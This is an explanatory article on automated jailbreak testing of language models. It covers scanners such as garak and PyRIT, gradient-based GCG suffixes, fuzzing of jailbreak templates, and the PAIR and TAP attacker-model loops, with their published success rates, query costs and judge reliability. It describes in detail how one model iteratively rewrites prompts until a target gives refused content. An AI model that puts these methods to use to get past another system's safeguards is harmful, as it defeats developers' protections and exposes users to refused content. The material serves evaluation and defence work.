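# Attacker-model loops and fuzzing in LLM vulnerability scanners

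## Why testers moved from gradients to prompts alone

An LLM vulnerability scanner is a program that sends test prompts to a large language model (LLM), or to an application built on one, and checks the replies for behaviour the developer wants to rule out. The simplest scanners work through a stored list of prompts. Others use the model's replies to create new prompts during the test, mainly in two ways. In an attacker-model loop, a second language model reads each reply and rewrites the prompt. In fuzzing, a technique from software testing, a program makes many variants of existing prompts and keeps those that work. Both methods require only the ability to send prompts and read replies, which any paying customer of a commercial model has.

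Much of this testing concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to give content its developer trained it to refuse. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fuzzing, divides a jailbreak into a question, which the model would refuse if asked it alone, and a template, the reusable text around it. One template can be used with many questions, so a working template is a more serious finding than a single working prompt.

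Developers look for jailbreaks before releasing a model because users will try to find them. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with this case, in which Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. Writing test prompts by hand is slow and expensive, and human testers also overlook things.

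The word "scanner" comes from network security. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their open-source tool of that name to Nmap, a 1997 program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. garak instead sends prompts and analyses the model's replies. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, which describes version 0.18.0, the tool has more than 190 tests for jailbreaks, data leakage, false claims and other weaknesses. The comparison with Nmap is limited because an open network port is a plain fact about a machine, while a model's reply is a failure only if somebody has decided that the model should not give it, and Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model with no policy has no failure mode.

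### What the weights make possible

A tester with white-box access to a model has its architecture and its weights, the numbers produced by training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed how far a tester can get with the weights. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request as it is and adds a suffix of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. It then looks for the suffix that makes a compliant opening to the reply as likely as possible. If x is the whole prompt and y* the chosen opening, GCG minimises the loss

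L(x) = −log p(y* | x).

Tokens are discrete, so the search has to swap whole tokens rather than make slight changes, as it could to a pixel's brightness. A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow 640,000 single swaps, which is too many to try. GCG uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would lower the loss, draws a random batch from the most promising ones, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the best. It then repeats the process from the new suffix. On Vicuna, an open-weight model of the time, Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours this way.

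GCG used about 256,000 queries per behaviour in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which ran it for 500 rounds with a batch of 512 as a comparison for PAIR, the paper's own attacker-model loop. These queries ran on a local copy of the model, where each one takes little compute. Through a commercial interface, at one query a second, they would take about three days per behaviour, and the interface would still not return the gradient that GCG uses to pick candidates. The paper could report direct GCG results for only two of its seven targets, Vicuna and Llama-2, because the other five were commercial models with no public weights.

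A tester without access to a closed model's gradients can find a suffix on open models and send the finished text to the closed one. Zou and colleagues reported success rates with transferred suffixes of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. When Chao and colleagues later transferred suffixes that had worked on Vicuna, 57% worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on two versions of Claude. These results show how much a transferred attack depends on the pair of models. The two papers used different requests, model versions and ways of counting successes, so the drop on GPT-4 does not measure how much that model had improved. A tester whose transferred suffix fails cannot tell whether the target is robust or the suffix merely suited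 another model.

GCG suffixes also tend to look like gibberish. That matters less to an attacker than to a developer who wants to know what ordinary users might run into. Perez and colleagues had already insisted on well-formed natural language for this reason.

### Libraries made for classifiers

Tools for attacking machine-learning models existed well before chatbots, and some needed no gradients. But they suited chatbots poorly because they were designed for a different kind of model.

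The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, is the clearest case. In the formal set-up that Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, give for it, the model is a classifier C whose output is always one of K labels, and the input is usually an image. An untargeted attack is a change ρ(x) to the input x that alters the label,

C(x + ρ(x)) ≠ C(x),

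while the size of ρ(x) stays small. ART included several black-box attacks, and a tester could wrap any Python function as a target. But the wrapped function had to return a score for each of the K classes. A chatbot's reply comes from no fixed list of labels, so there is no label to flip. Nor is there any reason to keep the change small, since a jailbreak prompt may look nothing like the plain request.

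TextAttack, a later library, worked on text. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a film review in which replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changed a classifier's verdict from 99% positive to 100% negative. The library breaks an attack into a goal function that tests for success, constraints that mostly preserve meaning, a transformation that proposes edits and a search method that repeatedly queries the model. This structure is close to the loops that came later. Some goal functions handled translation, where the output is free text, but none could determine from an open-ended answer whether the model should have refused.

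In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line tool that put a common layer over ART and TextAttack so that security staff could use published attacks without writing machine-learning code. Microsoft already used the term "vulnerability scanning" for AI systems in the announcement, though the attacks were meant to evade or steal models. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 organisations said they did not have the right tools to secure their AI systems. Less than three years later, Microsoft (2024) wrote that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but did not meet its needs for generative AI, and released a new toolkit, PyRIT. One reason was that a generative system can answer the same input differently each time, so testers have to try the same input repeatedly. Another was that testers now had to look for harmful or inaccurate content as well as security flaws.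 Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *PyRIT* that Counterfit and other tools of its generation did not support attacks on generative models.

According to Derczynski and colleagues, people testing language models had to reimplement a paper's method themselves unless the researchers had published their code, until the new tools arrived.

### Two ancestors

Researchers have used one language model to test another since at least February 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published their tests of a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the test questions, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive answers. The method did not require white-box access to the chatbot or the classifier. Gopher generated half a million questions without any examples of questions that had drawn offensive replies,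 and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

The team then used those results to make the questions harder, training the question-writing model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for each offensive reply. In the most aggressive setting, the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions shared a single word. Using past successes to guide a search for failures raises the success rate, but it may uncover fewer distinct weaknesses because the search repeats what already worked.

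Fuzzing is much older, and Yu and colleagues trace it to Miller and colleagues in 1990. A fuzzer feeds a program random or semi-random inputs until it fails. Modern fuzzers start from a pool of sample inputs called seeds, pick one, mutate it and run the program on the result. If the program crashes or takes a path through its code that no earlier input took, the new input joins the pool and may be mutated in turn.

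A black-box language model does not crash when it gives a forbidden answer, and the tester cannot see which path the computation took, so neither of the signals used in software fuzzing is available. Yu and colleagues' GPTFuzzer therefore keeps a mutated jailbreak template when a separate model judges the reply a success. The rest of the cycle is much the same as in software fuzzing.

### One loop, step by step

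Suppose a shop tells its support chatbot never to print the code word "marigold", and a tester wants to know whether prompts alone can make it print the word. The chatbot is the *target*, the model or application under test. The objective is a reply that contains the word.

A second language model, the *attacker model*, receives the objective and writes a prompt. Sending that prompt to the target is one *query*. The *judge* scores the reply 1 if it counts as a failure of the target and 0 otherwise. A judge can be a language model, a trained classifier or a simple rule, and here a search for the string "marigold" is enough. After a 0, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes another prompt. The loop ends at the first 1 or when it reaches its *query budget*, the maximum number of queries the tester allows.

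Suppose the budget is 20 tries and the code word appears on the seventh. The test has used seven queries to the target model, seven calls to the attacker model and seven checks by the judge. If the judge were also a language model, that would make 21 model calls, but "queries per success" would count only the seven to the target. If the tester tries 50 code words and extracts 30 of them within the budget, the *attack success rate* is 60%.

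Chao and colleagues write the problem in one line: find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P).

Here q_T(P) is the probability distribution over the target's possible replies to P, and ~ means that R is drawn at random from it. The same prompt can therefore fail once and succeed the next time, even if the target hasn't changed. According to NVIDIA, garak allows for this by collecting five replies to each prompt by default.

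The attacker model replaces GCG's gradient as the source of suggestions for what to try next. It bases its suggestions on the target's refusals, so they are not guaranteed to point in a useful direction. It also produces only one prompt per turn of the loop, against 512 candidates per round in the GCG comparison. The method depends on an accurate judge, since a wrong verdict both misleads the attacker model and corrupts the final count. A string search is nearly foolproof for detecting "marigold" but would be useless for most of what developers care about.

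### Fixed, adaptive and cached tests

A test with a *fixed prompt list* sends the same prompts regardless of how the target responds. It takes little compute, needs no attacker model, and lets a developer compare two versions of a model on identical questions. But it becomes less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers fix the specific weaknesses a public list exposes, and that the list may end up in training data. Scores then improve but become a worse measure of how the model handles prompts that aren't on the list. In a small 2023 example from Yu and colleagues, a human-written template that worked on one version of ChatGPT failed on its successor, but the same template with some added text worked on both. A tester whose fixed list held only the original template would have concluded that the weakness was gone.

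In an *adaptive test*, the next prompt depends on the target's earlier replies, as in the marigold loop. An adaptive test can find the altered template that the list misses. But it needs at least one extra model, and its results are harder to compare because two targets will rarely receive the same prompts.

A *cached test* replays prompts that an adaptive method produced earlier, usually against another model. The list is fixed, so, as with the transferred GCG suffixes, the target may pass only because the prompts suited a different model. The label in a scan report can hide this. The garak documentation lists live versions of PAIR and of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a related method that explores several rewrites at once. Both live versions are off by default, and each needs two models besides the target. A third test, TAPCached, reads stored TAP prompts from a file and is on by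 default. A clean result under "TAP" in a default garak scan therefore shows that the target resisted an old set of prompts, but not what a live search would have found.

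## PAIR: one model rewrites a prompt against another

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, runs many copies of the marigold loop side by side and gives the attacker model a written history. Chao and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, revised the paper in July 2024 and published it at an IEEE conference in 2025. The revision used a different attacker model and new test objectives, so there are two sets of results, one from 2023 and one from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all the target models in both.

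### The four steps

One round of PAIR runs as follows.

1. Generate: the attacker model A writes a prompt, P ~ q_A(C), where C is the history of the run so far. In the first round C is empty and A has only its instructions.
2. Query: the target T receives P and replies, R ~ q_T(P).
3. Score: the judge computes S = JUDGE(P, R). If S counts as a success, the run returns P and stops.
4. Refine: otherwise the program adds P, R and S to C, and A writes the next prompt from the longer history.

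If no prompt succeeds within K rounds, the run ends without a result. The formal objective is to find a prompt P whose response R gives JUDGE(P, R) = 1. The harmful request is not part of that formula, but is given in the instructions to both the attacker model and the judge.

The attacker model samples each prompt from q_A(C), where C is the whole history, and the target samples its reply from q_T(P), where P is the latest prompt alone. The program opens a new conversation with the target for each prompt, so earlier refusals cannot make the target more likely to refuse. A successful prompt therefore works without any earlier turns, and a developer can store it and test the next version of the model with it. But PAIR cannot find weaknesses that build up over several turns of one conversation, which Chao and colleagues leave to future work. When the history outgrows the attacker model's context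 window in very long runs, the program keeps only the most recent rounds.

The attacker model's instructions state the objective, fix the format of its answers, explain the score and supply worked examples. Each answer contains a short "improvement" note on what the last attempt got wrong and what to change, followed by the new prompt. Only the prompt goes to the target. The note is there because language models often do better when they write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought.

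The judge can return a graded score instead of a yes or no. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Suppose the shop's chatbot first refuses to discuss code words, then on the second try lists the flowers it sells but leaves out marigolds. A string search returns 0 both times, but a graded judge might return 1 and then 4, giving the attacker model evidence that the second attempt came closer.

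### Many short streams

PAIR runs N copies of this loop at once for each objective. Each copy, or *stream*, has its own history and no access to the others'. With K rounds per stream, the query budget is N × K. Chao and colleagues used three rounds per stream, with 20 streams in 2023 (at most 60 queries per objective) and 30 in 2024 (at most 90).

The streams differ because the attacker model runs at a temperature of one, so its output varies from one call to the next. In these experiments, the targets ran at a temperature of zero, at which a model gives much the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. Resending a prompt would have gained little, so nearly all the variety had to come from the attacker model.

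Chao and colleagues chose many short streams over a few long ones based on a test of 30 tasks, with GPT-3.5 as the target and depths from one to eight rounds. Successes were most likely on the first or second query, and each further round added less. Results got worse beyond 50 rounds, which they suggest may be because the attacker model was stuck repeating itself.

Later tests also found that most successes came in the early rounds. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR to 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The extra twelve rounds produced two more successes, 11% of the total. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to write prompts that the target would accept but that no longer asked for the forbidden content. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) allowed eight streams of up to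 twelve rounds against a much newer target, Claude Opus 4.8. The successes were somewhat more spread out but still came mostly in the first two rounds.

The success rate per query would fall with depth even if refinement had no effect, because the easy objectives drop out first. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that refinement stops working after round two. Take 100 objectives with one stream each, where 50 are easy and have a 60% chance of success per query, and 50 are hard and have a 2% chance. The first round succeeds on about 31. In the second round 69 remain, most of them hard, and about 13 succeed, or 19%. In the third round the rate is down to 10%, though the attacker model has become no worse. Repetition and drift are better reasons to keep streams short, and so is the fact that streams can run in parallel, while rounds must run in sequence.

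Breadth also raises the success rate by plain arithmetic. If every attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work this out for p = 1%. Over 90 attempts, which is also PAIR's 2024 budget, the probability of at least one success rises to about 60%. They warn that the formula may not fit adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. If half the objectives have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 attempts per objective succeed on only about 42% of objectives, instead of 60%.

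It is unclear how much of PAIR's success comes from refinement and how much from trying up to 90 times. A large share of the successes come in the first round, before the attacker model has seen any of the target's replies. Repetition can also produce failures without an attacker model. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, and a language-model judge found at least one failure for half of the requests. In 2023, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time on that model, with requests from the same 50-item subset. This doesn't show that repetition beats PAIR, because the two tests used different judges and temperatures, and some of the replies in the repetition test were incoherent. Still, a PAIR score needs to be compared with plain repetition before its success is credited to rewriting.

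In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the feedback, the judge's score, by running PAIR with two fixed attacker models and changing only the judge. Better judges more reliably picked the strongest prompt from a run. But the share of objectives on which at least one of 25 prompts worked hardly changed, which suggests that the attacker models made little use of the score. The target's replies, which the attackers still received, may have guided them more. A cleaner test of refinement would compare 30 streams of three rounds with 90 first-round prompts written without feedback.

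### Results on seven targets

The main 2024 experiment used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as the attacker model and took its 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. According to Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which reprints the PAIR paper as a chapter, the set has ten categories of ten behaviours each, chosen with OpenAI's usage policies in mind. The 2023 experiment had used Vicuna as the attacker model and 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection of 520 requests with many near-duplicates, including 24 for the same thing.

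The benchmark paper *JailbreakBench* (2024), which shares several authors with the PAIR paper, reports a third set of figures for four of the targets. Its run used the same attacker model, streams and depth, but with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

| Target | Success, 2023 | Queries per success, 2023 | Success, 2024 | Success in *JailbreakBench* | Average queries in *JailbreakBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
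| Vicuna | 100% | 11.9 | 88% | 69% | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% | 71% | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% | 34% | 51 |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | – | – | – |
| Gemini-Pro | – | – | 73% | – | – |
| Llama-2 | 10% | 33.8 | 4% | 0% | 88 |
| Claude-1 | 6% | 28.0 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude-2 | 6% | 17.7 | 0% | – | – |

(The 2024 version of the PAIR paper reprints the PaLM-2 figures under the heading "Gemini", with the same numbers.)

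In both years, PAIR succeeded on roughly half or more of the objectives for Vicuna and the GPT and Google models, but on 10% or fewer for Llama-2 and the two Claude models. Chao and colleagues suggest that extensive safety training may explain Llama-2's resistance. But Llama-2 was much less resistant to other methods, so testing it only with PAIR would have greatly overstated its robustness. GCG, which had access to Llama-2's weights, succeeded 54% of the time on the same 50 requests. In *JailbreakBench*, where PAIR failed on all 100 behaviours, a method that combines a hand-made template with random search succeeded on 90 of them.

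The 2024 column and the *JailbreakBench* column also disagree, although the settings were nearly the same. Success in *JailbreakBench* was 19 points lower on Vicuna and 14 lower on GPT-4, but 20 higher on GPT-3.5. A stricter judge could explain the two drops but not the rise. The choice of judge can change a score by this much. In a small PAIR run by Nguyen and colleagues, with three streams of three rounds, the success rate on Vicuna-7B was 96%, 44% or 34% depending on which of three judges scored the responses. Differences of ten or twenty points between published PAIR results are therefore weak evidence about the targets.

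### Is it twenty queries?

The title of the PAIR paper mentions jailbreaks "in twenty queries", and the abstract says that PAIR "often requires fewer than twenty". In the 2023 version's list of contributions, Chao and colleagues went further, writing that PAIR jailbroke Vicuna every time and the two GPT models in 60% of cases, all with fewer than twenty queries. The table supports only the weaker claim that successful jailbreaks took an average of 11.9 queries on Vicuna, 15.6 on GPT-3.5 and 16.6 on GPT-4. Each objective had a budget of 60 queries, so some successes may well have taken more than twenty.

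Five of the seven averages from 2023 are below twenty queries. The exceptions are Llama-2, at 33.8, and Claude-1, at 28.0. A tester who stopped at twenty queries would have missed at least some of the successes on those two. The averages for the most resistant targets are also based on few successes, five on Llama-2 and three on each Claude model. Because the averages cover only successes, they leave out the queries PAIR used on objectives it never achieved.

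The average query counts in *JailbreakBench* are all higher, from 30 on GPT-3.5 to 88 on Llama-2. They evidently include failures, because Llama-2 has an average despite having no successes, so they don't refute the title. But they are closer to the number of queries a tester would send. The title fairly describes a typical success on the easier targets of 2023.

Twenty or even ninety queries is far fewer than GCG's 256,000, the comparison Chao and colleagues cared about. In the 2023 experiments, PAIR took about five minutes on average and GCG about 150 minutes on the same kind of graphics processor. Robey reports that by the 2024 version, a successful search took 34 seconds on average, cost about three cents in fees and needed no specialised hardware.

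### What changes when the parts change

Chao and colleagues tested three attacker models on the 100 behaviours, with Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88%, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Vicuna also beat GPT-3.5 in an earlier test against PaLM-2, by 72% to 58%, even though GPT-3.5 did better on standard benchmarks of the time. Chao and colleagues offer several possible reasons. GPT-3.5 had more safeguards, which may have limited the attacks it wrote, and Vicuna may have followed the instructions more closely. With an open-weight model, the program can also write the start of the answer itself, which keeps the format intact, whereas GPT-3.5 tended to invent an improvement note in the first round, when there was nothing to improve.

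Panfilov and colleagues give some support to the first reason. They trained 22 open-weight models further to remove their refusals, then used them to attack 29 targets with PAIR and three related methods, in more than 600 combinations. The models' average attack success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The general pattern is that more capable models make better attackers once they no longer refuse, but GPT-3.5 was not among the attackers, so its own case remains unexplained.

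They also found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If an old PAIR configuration with a 2023 attacker model scores near zero against a current target, the result may show only that the target is more capable than the attacker. The choice of attacker can also matter far more than the 2024 test suggests, because Vicuna was such an easy target that a better attacker had little room to improve the results. Against the more resistant Llama-3-8B, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* reports a success rate of 20% for PAIR with Vicuna as the attacker model and 66% with Mixtral. Two scan reports that both list "PAIR" are not comparable unless they also name the attacker model.

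The evidence for the improvement note is weaker. With Mixtral attacking Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 93% of the behaviours with the note and 87% without it, but the same pair of models scored 88% in the main results. The attacker model's random sampling could easily produce that five-point difference between runs, so the note's six-point effect may be hardly larger than the noise. In the 2023 test, with Vicuna attacking PaLM-2, removing the note lowered success from 72% to 56%, although this is a difference of only eight objectives out of 50. Since both tests point the same way, the note probably helps, but neither test shows by how much.

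In the 2023 test, Chao and colleagues also removed the worked examples from the attacker model's instructions. The success rate barely changed, falling from 72% to 70%, but successful attacks took an average of 21.3 queries instead of 14.6. They found the resulting prompts more direct and less inventive.

### Sending the prompts to other models

Because each successful prompt is self-contained, Chao and colleagues could send it unchanged to other models. In the 2023 experiment, prompts that had worked on GPT-4 worked on Vicuna 60% of the time, on GPT-3.5 43%, on PaLM-2 27% and on Llama-2 3%. Prompts that had worked on Vicuna, a much easier target, did worse, working on PaLM-2 18% of the time, on GPT-3.5 12%, on GPT-4 6% and never on Llama-2. No prompt from either source worked on Claude-1 or Claude-2.

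Chao and colleagues argue that PAIR's prompts transfer better than GCG's suffixes because they are ordinary language, and models trained in similar ways share weaknesses to it. The 2023 numbers are weak evidence for this. GCG's Vicuna suffixes worked 10% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, which puts PAIR ahead by about one prompt on each. The gap was larger only on PaLM-2, where PAIR's prompts worked 18% of the time and GCG's suffixes 6%. Chao and colleagues also suspected that providers had already patched their models against GCG. GCG's rate on GPT-3.5 was far higher in the 2024 version, so the result depends on which requests are chosen and how successes are counted.

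The prompts that PAIR had found on Vicuna worked 6% of the time on GPT-4, while PAIR running directly against GPT-4 succeeded on 62% of the objectives. On PaLM-2 the figures were 18% and 72%. A cached test built from the Vicuna prompts would have missed most of the weaknesses that a live run found with the same method and attacker model.

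## Tree of Attacks with Pruning: searching several rewrites at once

PAIR gives every stream the same three rounds, whether its first prompt came close or missed completely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) instead generates several rewrites of each prompt, drops the ones that look useless and continues from the rest. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues built TAP on PAIR's framework in *Tree of Attacks* (2023) and later added results on targets released in 2024.

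Tree of Attacks with Pruning was designed to fix two faults observed in PAIR. All of PAIR's streams start from the same empty history, and many of the first-round prompts followed nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker model's prompts were also off-topic, meaning they no longer asked for what the objective required.

### One round of the search

TAP keeps its prompts in a tree. Each node holds one prompt, together with the history of prompts, replies and scores on the path that led to it. The root holds the objective and an empty history, and the nodes at the current ends of the tree are its leaves. Three numbers set the size of the search:

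- the branching factor b is how many new prompts the attacker model writes from each leaf;
- the width w is the largest number of leaves that survive a round;
- the depth d is the largest number of rounds.

One round then runs as follows.

1. Branch: for each leaf, the attacker model reads that leaf's history and writes b new prompts.
2. Remove off-topic prompts: an evaluator model compares each new prompt with the objective and answers yes or no to whether both ask for the same thing. The program deletes every prompt that gets a no, so the target never receives it.
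3. Query and score: the program sends each remaining prompt to the target, and the judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. Keep the best: if more than w leaves remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deletes the others.

If no prompt succeeds within d rounds, the search ends without a result. In Mehrotra and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4 was both evaluator and judge, with different instructions for each job.

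*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a general technique that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only a fixed number of the best. If S is the current set of leaves and C the set of new prompts written from them, the next set is

S′ = the w highest-scoring prompts in {P ∈ C : P is on topic}.

C has at most b × w members, so the tree cannot grow without limit.

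A single PAIR stream is equivalent to TAP with b = 1 and no pruning, so there is only one leaf, and each round adds one rewrite to it. In practice, PAIR runs many short chains, each from scratch, while TAP grows one tree up to ten rounds deep.

### A small tree

This example uses the shop's chatbot again, with the code word "marigold" as the objective, b = 2 and w = 2. The scores below are invented.

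| Prompt | Written from | On topic? | Sent? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | root | yes | yes | 2 | kept |
| B | root | yes | yes | 4 | kept |
| A1 | A | yes | yes | 5 | kept |
| A2 | A | no | no | – | dropped before sending |
| B1 | B | yes | yes | 3 | dropped after scoring |
| B2 | B | yes | yes | 6 | kept |

In the first round, the attacker model writes A and B. Both are on topic, so the target receives both, and the search keeps both because there are only two leaves. The second round produces four rewrites, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The evaluator rejects A2, and the target receives the other three. B1 scores lowest of those, so the search drops it. A third round would start from A1 and B2.

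The two rounds took 22 model calls: five queries to the target, six calls to the attacker model, six topic checks and five scores from the judge. Removing A2 saved one query and one score, but A2 had already used an attacker call and a topic check. Removing it therefore reduced queries by a larger share than total model calls. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran TAP with a limit of 20 queries per request and recorded an average of about 50 calls to the attacker model.

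With w = 1, the program would have dropped A after the first round and never found A1, which outscored B. A larger w doesn't guarantee variety, though. If B1 had scored 7, both survivors would have descended from B, and A's approach would have disappeared from the tree. Branches affect each other only through this pruning, since the attacker model rewrites A without seeing what happened to B.

### Results against PAIR

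Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on the 50 AdvBench requests from the 2023 PAIR paper. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. TAP ran with b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The query averages cover all requests, including those where a method failed.

| Target | TAP success | TAP mean queries | PAIR success | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
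| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |

TAP had the higher success rate on all nine targets, and on six of them it also sent fewer queries. Llama-2 resisted both methods.

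A method that succeeds more often tends to use fewer queries on average, because each success ends the search early. On GPT-4o, however, this doesn't fully explain TAP's lower average. PAIR failed on 22% of objectives there. If each failure used the full budget of 60 queries, as the Llama-2 figure suggests, failures account for about 13 of PAIR's average of 40.3 queries. Its successes would then have averaged about 35 queries each, more than twice TAP's average across all objectives.

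On Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP averaged 116 queries per objective, nearly double the most that PAIR could send, because TAP's settings allow several hundred. Some of the 36-point gap may come from the extra attempts rather than from how TAP chose them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which attack is better rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons of success rates. Comparing TAP with PAIR is open to that objection because their query limits differ so much.

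### How firm is the gap?

Fifty requests is a small sample. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for a test with 75 successes in 150 requests. The same formula gives 78% to 97% for TAP's 45 successes on GPT-4, and 45% to 74% for PAIR's 30. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which requests happened to be in the set. On GPT-4o the ranges do overlap, at 83% to 99% for TAP and 64% to 88% for PAIR. On Llama-2, TAP had two successes and PAIR had none, which is not evidence of a difference.

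These intervals leave out the randomness of the attacker model, which can be measured only by repeating the whole experiment. Nguyen and colleagues advise treating differences without such repeats as descriptive. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an outside rerun, gives some idea of the spread. It used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code and ran each under its paper's settings. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests with GPT-4o as the target, compared with 94% originally. Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced rate differed from the published one by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. The four-point gap on Vicuna is smaller than that average, while gaps of 30 or 40 points are far larger.

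Mehrotra and colleagues also tested 123 new requests, which they compiled after finishing the other experiments so that the set could not influence TAP's design. With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 89% of them and PAIR on 60%, almost the same as before. They are therefore unlikely to have tuned TAP to the original 50 requests. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of request, because a language model wrote the new ones as variants of the old.

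TAP's lead over PAIR depends on who grades the replies. GPT-4 decided when each search had succeeded, and the success rates in the table also come from its verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating those roles where possible. Mehrotra and colleagues also graded the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. TAP still led on every target, but its lead shrank from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 (74% against 60%) and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo (76% against 58%). On GPT-4o it grew from 16 points to 26. They put GPT-4's false-positive rate at 13% and its false-negative rate at zero. A false-negative rate of zero is hard to reconcile with PAIR's result on GPT-4 Turbo, which rose from 44% to 58% when people did the grading.

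Every search in the original comparison used the same attacker model, Vicuna-13B, against targets from 2023 and 2024. A study by He and colleagues changed several of these conditions at once. It used 200 requests from HarmBench, another public set, with the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. It also limited both methods to 100 queries per request.

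| Target | TAP success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.5% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.0% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| Average | 70.3% | 60.8% |

TAP still did better than PAIR on average, but by a much smaller margin than on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in the original paper, and PAIR did better on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Even this smaller margin may overstate TAP's advantage, because He and colleagues ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 rounds, although Chao and colleagues had found that long chains do worse than many short streams. Testing TAP against 30 short PAIR streams under the same query limit would be more informative.

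PAIR did better than TAP in at least one set of tests. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests related to crimes under US law, tested both methods on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR drew replies with high harmfulness scores from both models. TAP did clearly worse, and on Gemma-2B the scores stayed close to baseline in most crime categories. He and colleagues found that TAP did better on the same Llama model, so the ranking evidently depends on the set-up as well as the target.

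### What branching and pruning each add

To find out which parts of TAP matter, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Variant | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Off-topic prompts not removed | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching (b = 1) | 48% | 33.1 |

When off-topic prompts were not pruned, the attack used more than twice as many queries and succeeded less often. (One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly gives this variant's success rate as higher.) It used more queries because the target also received prompts that could not have achieved the objective. The success rate fell because width was still limited to the ten highest-scoring prompts after each round, so off-topic prompts could take the places of useful ones.

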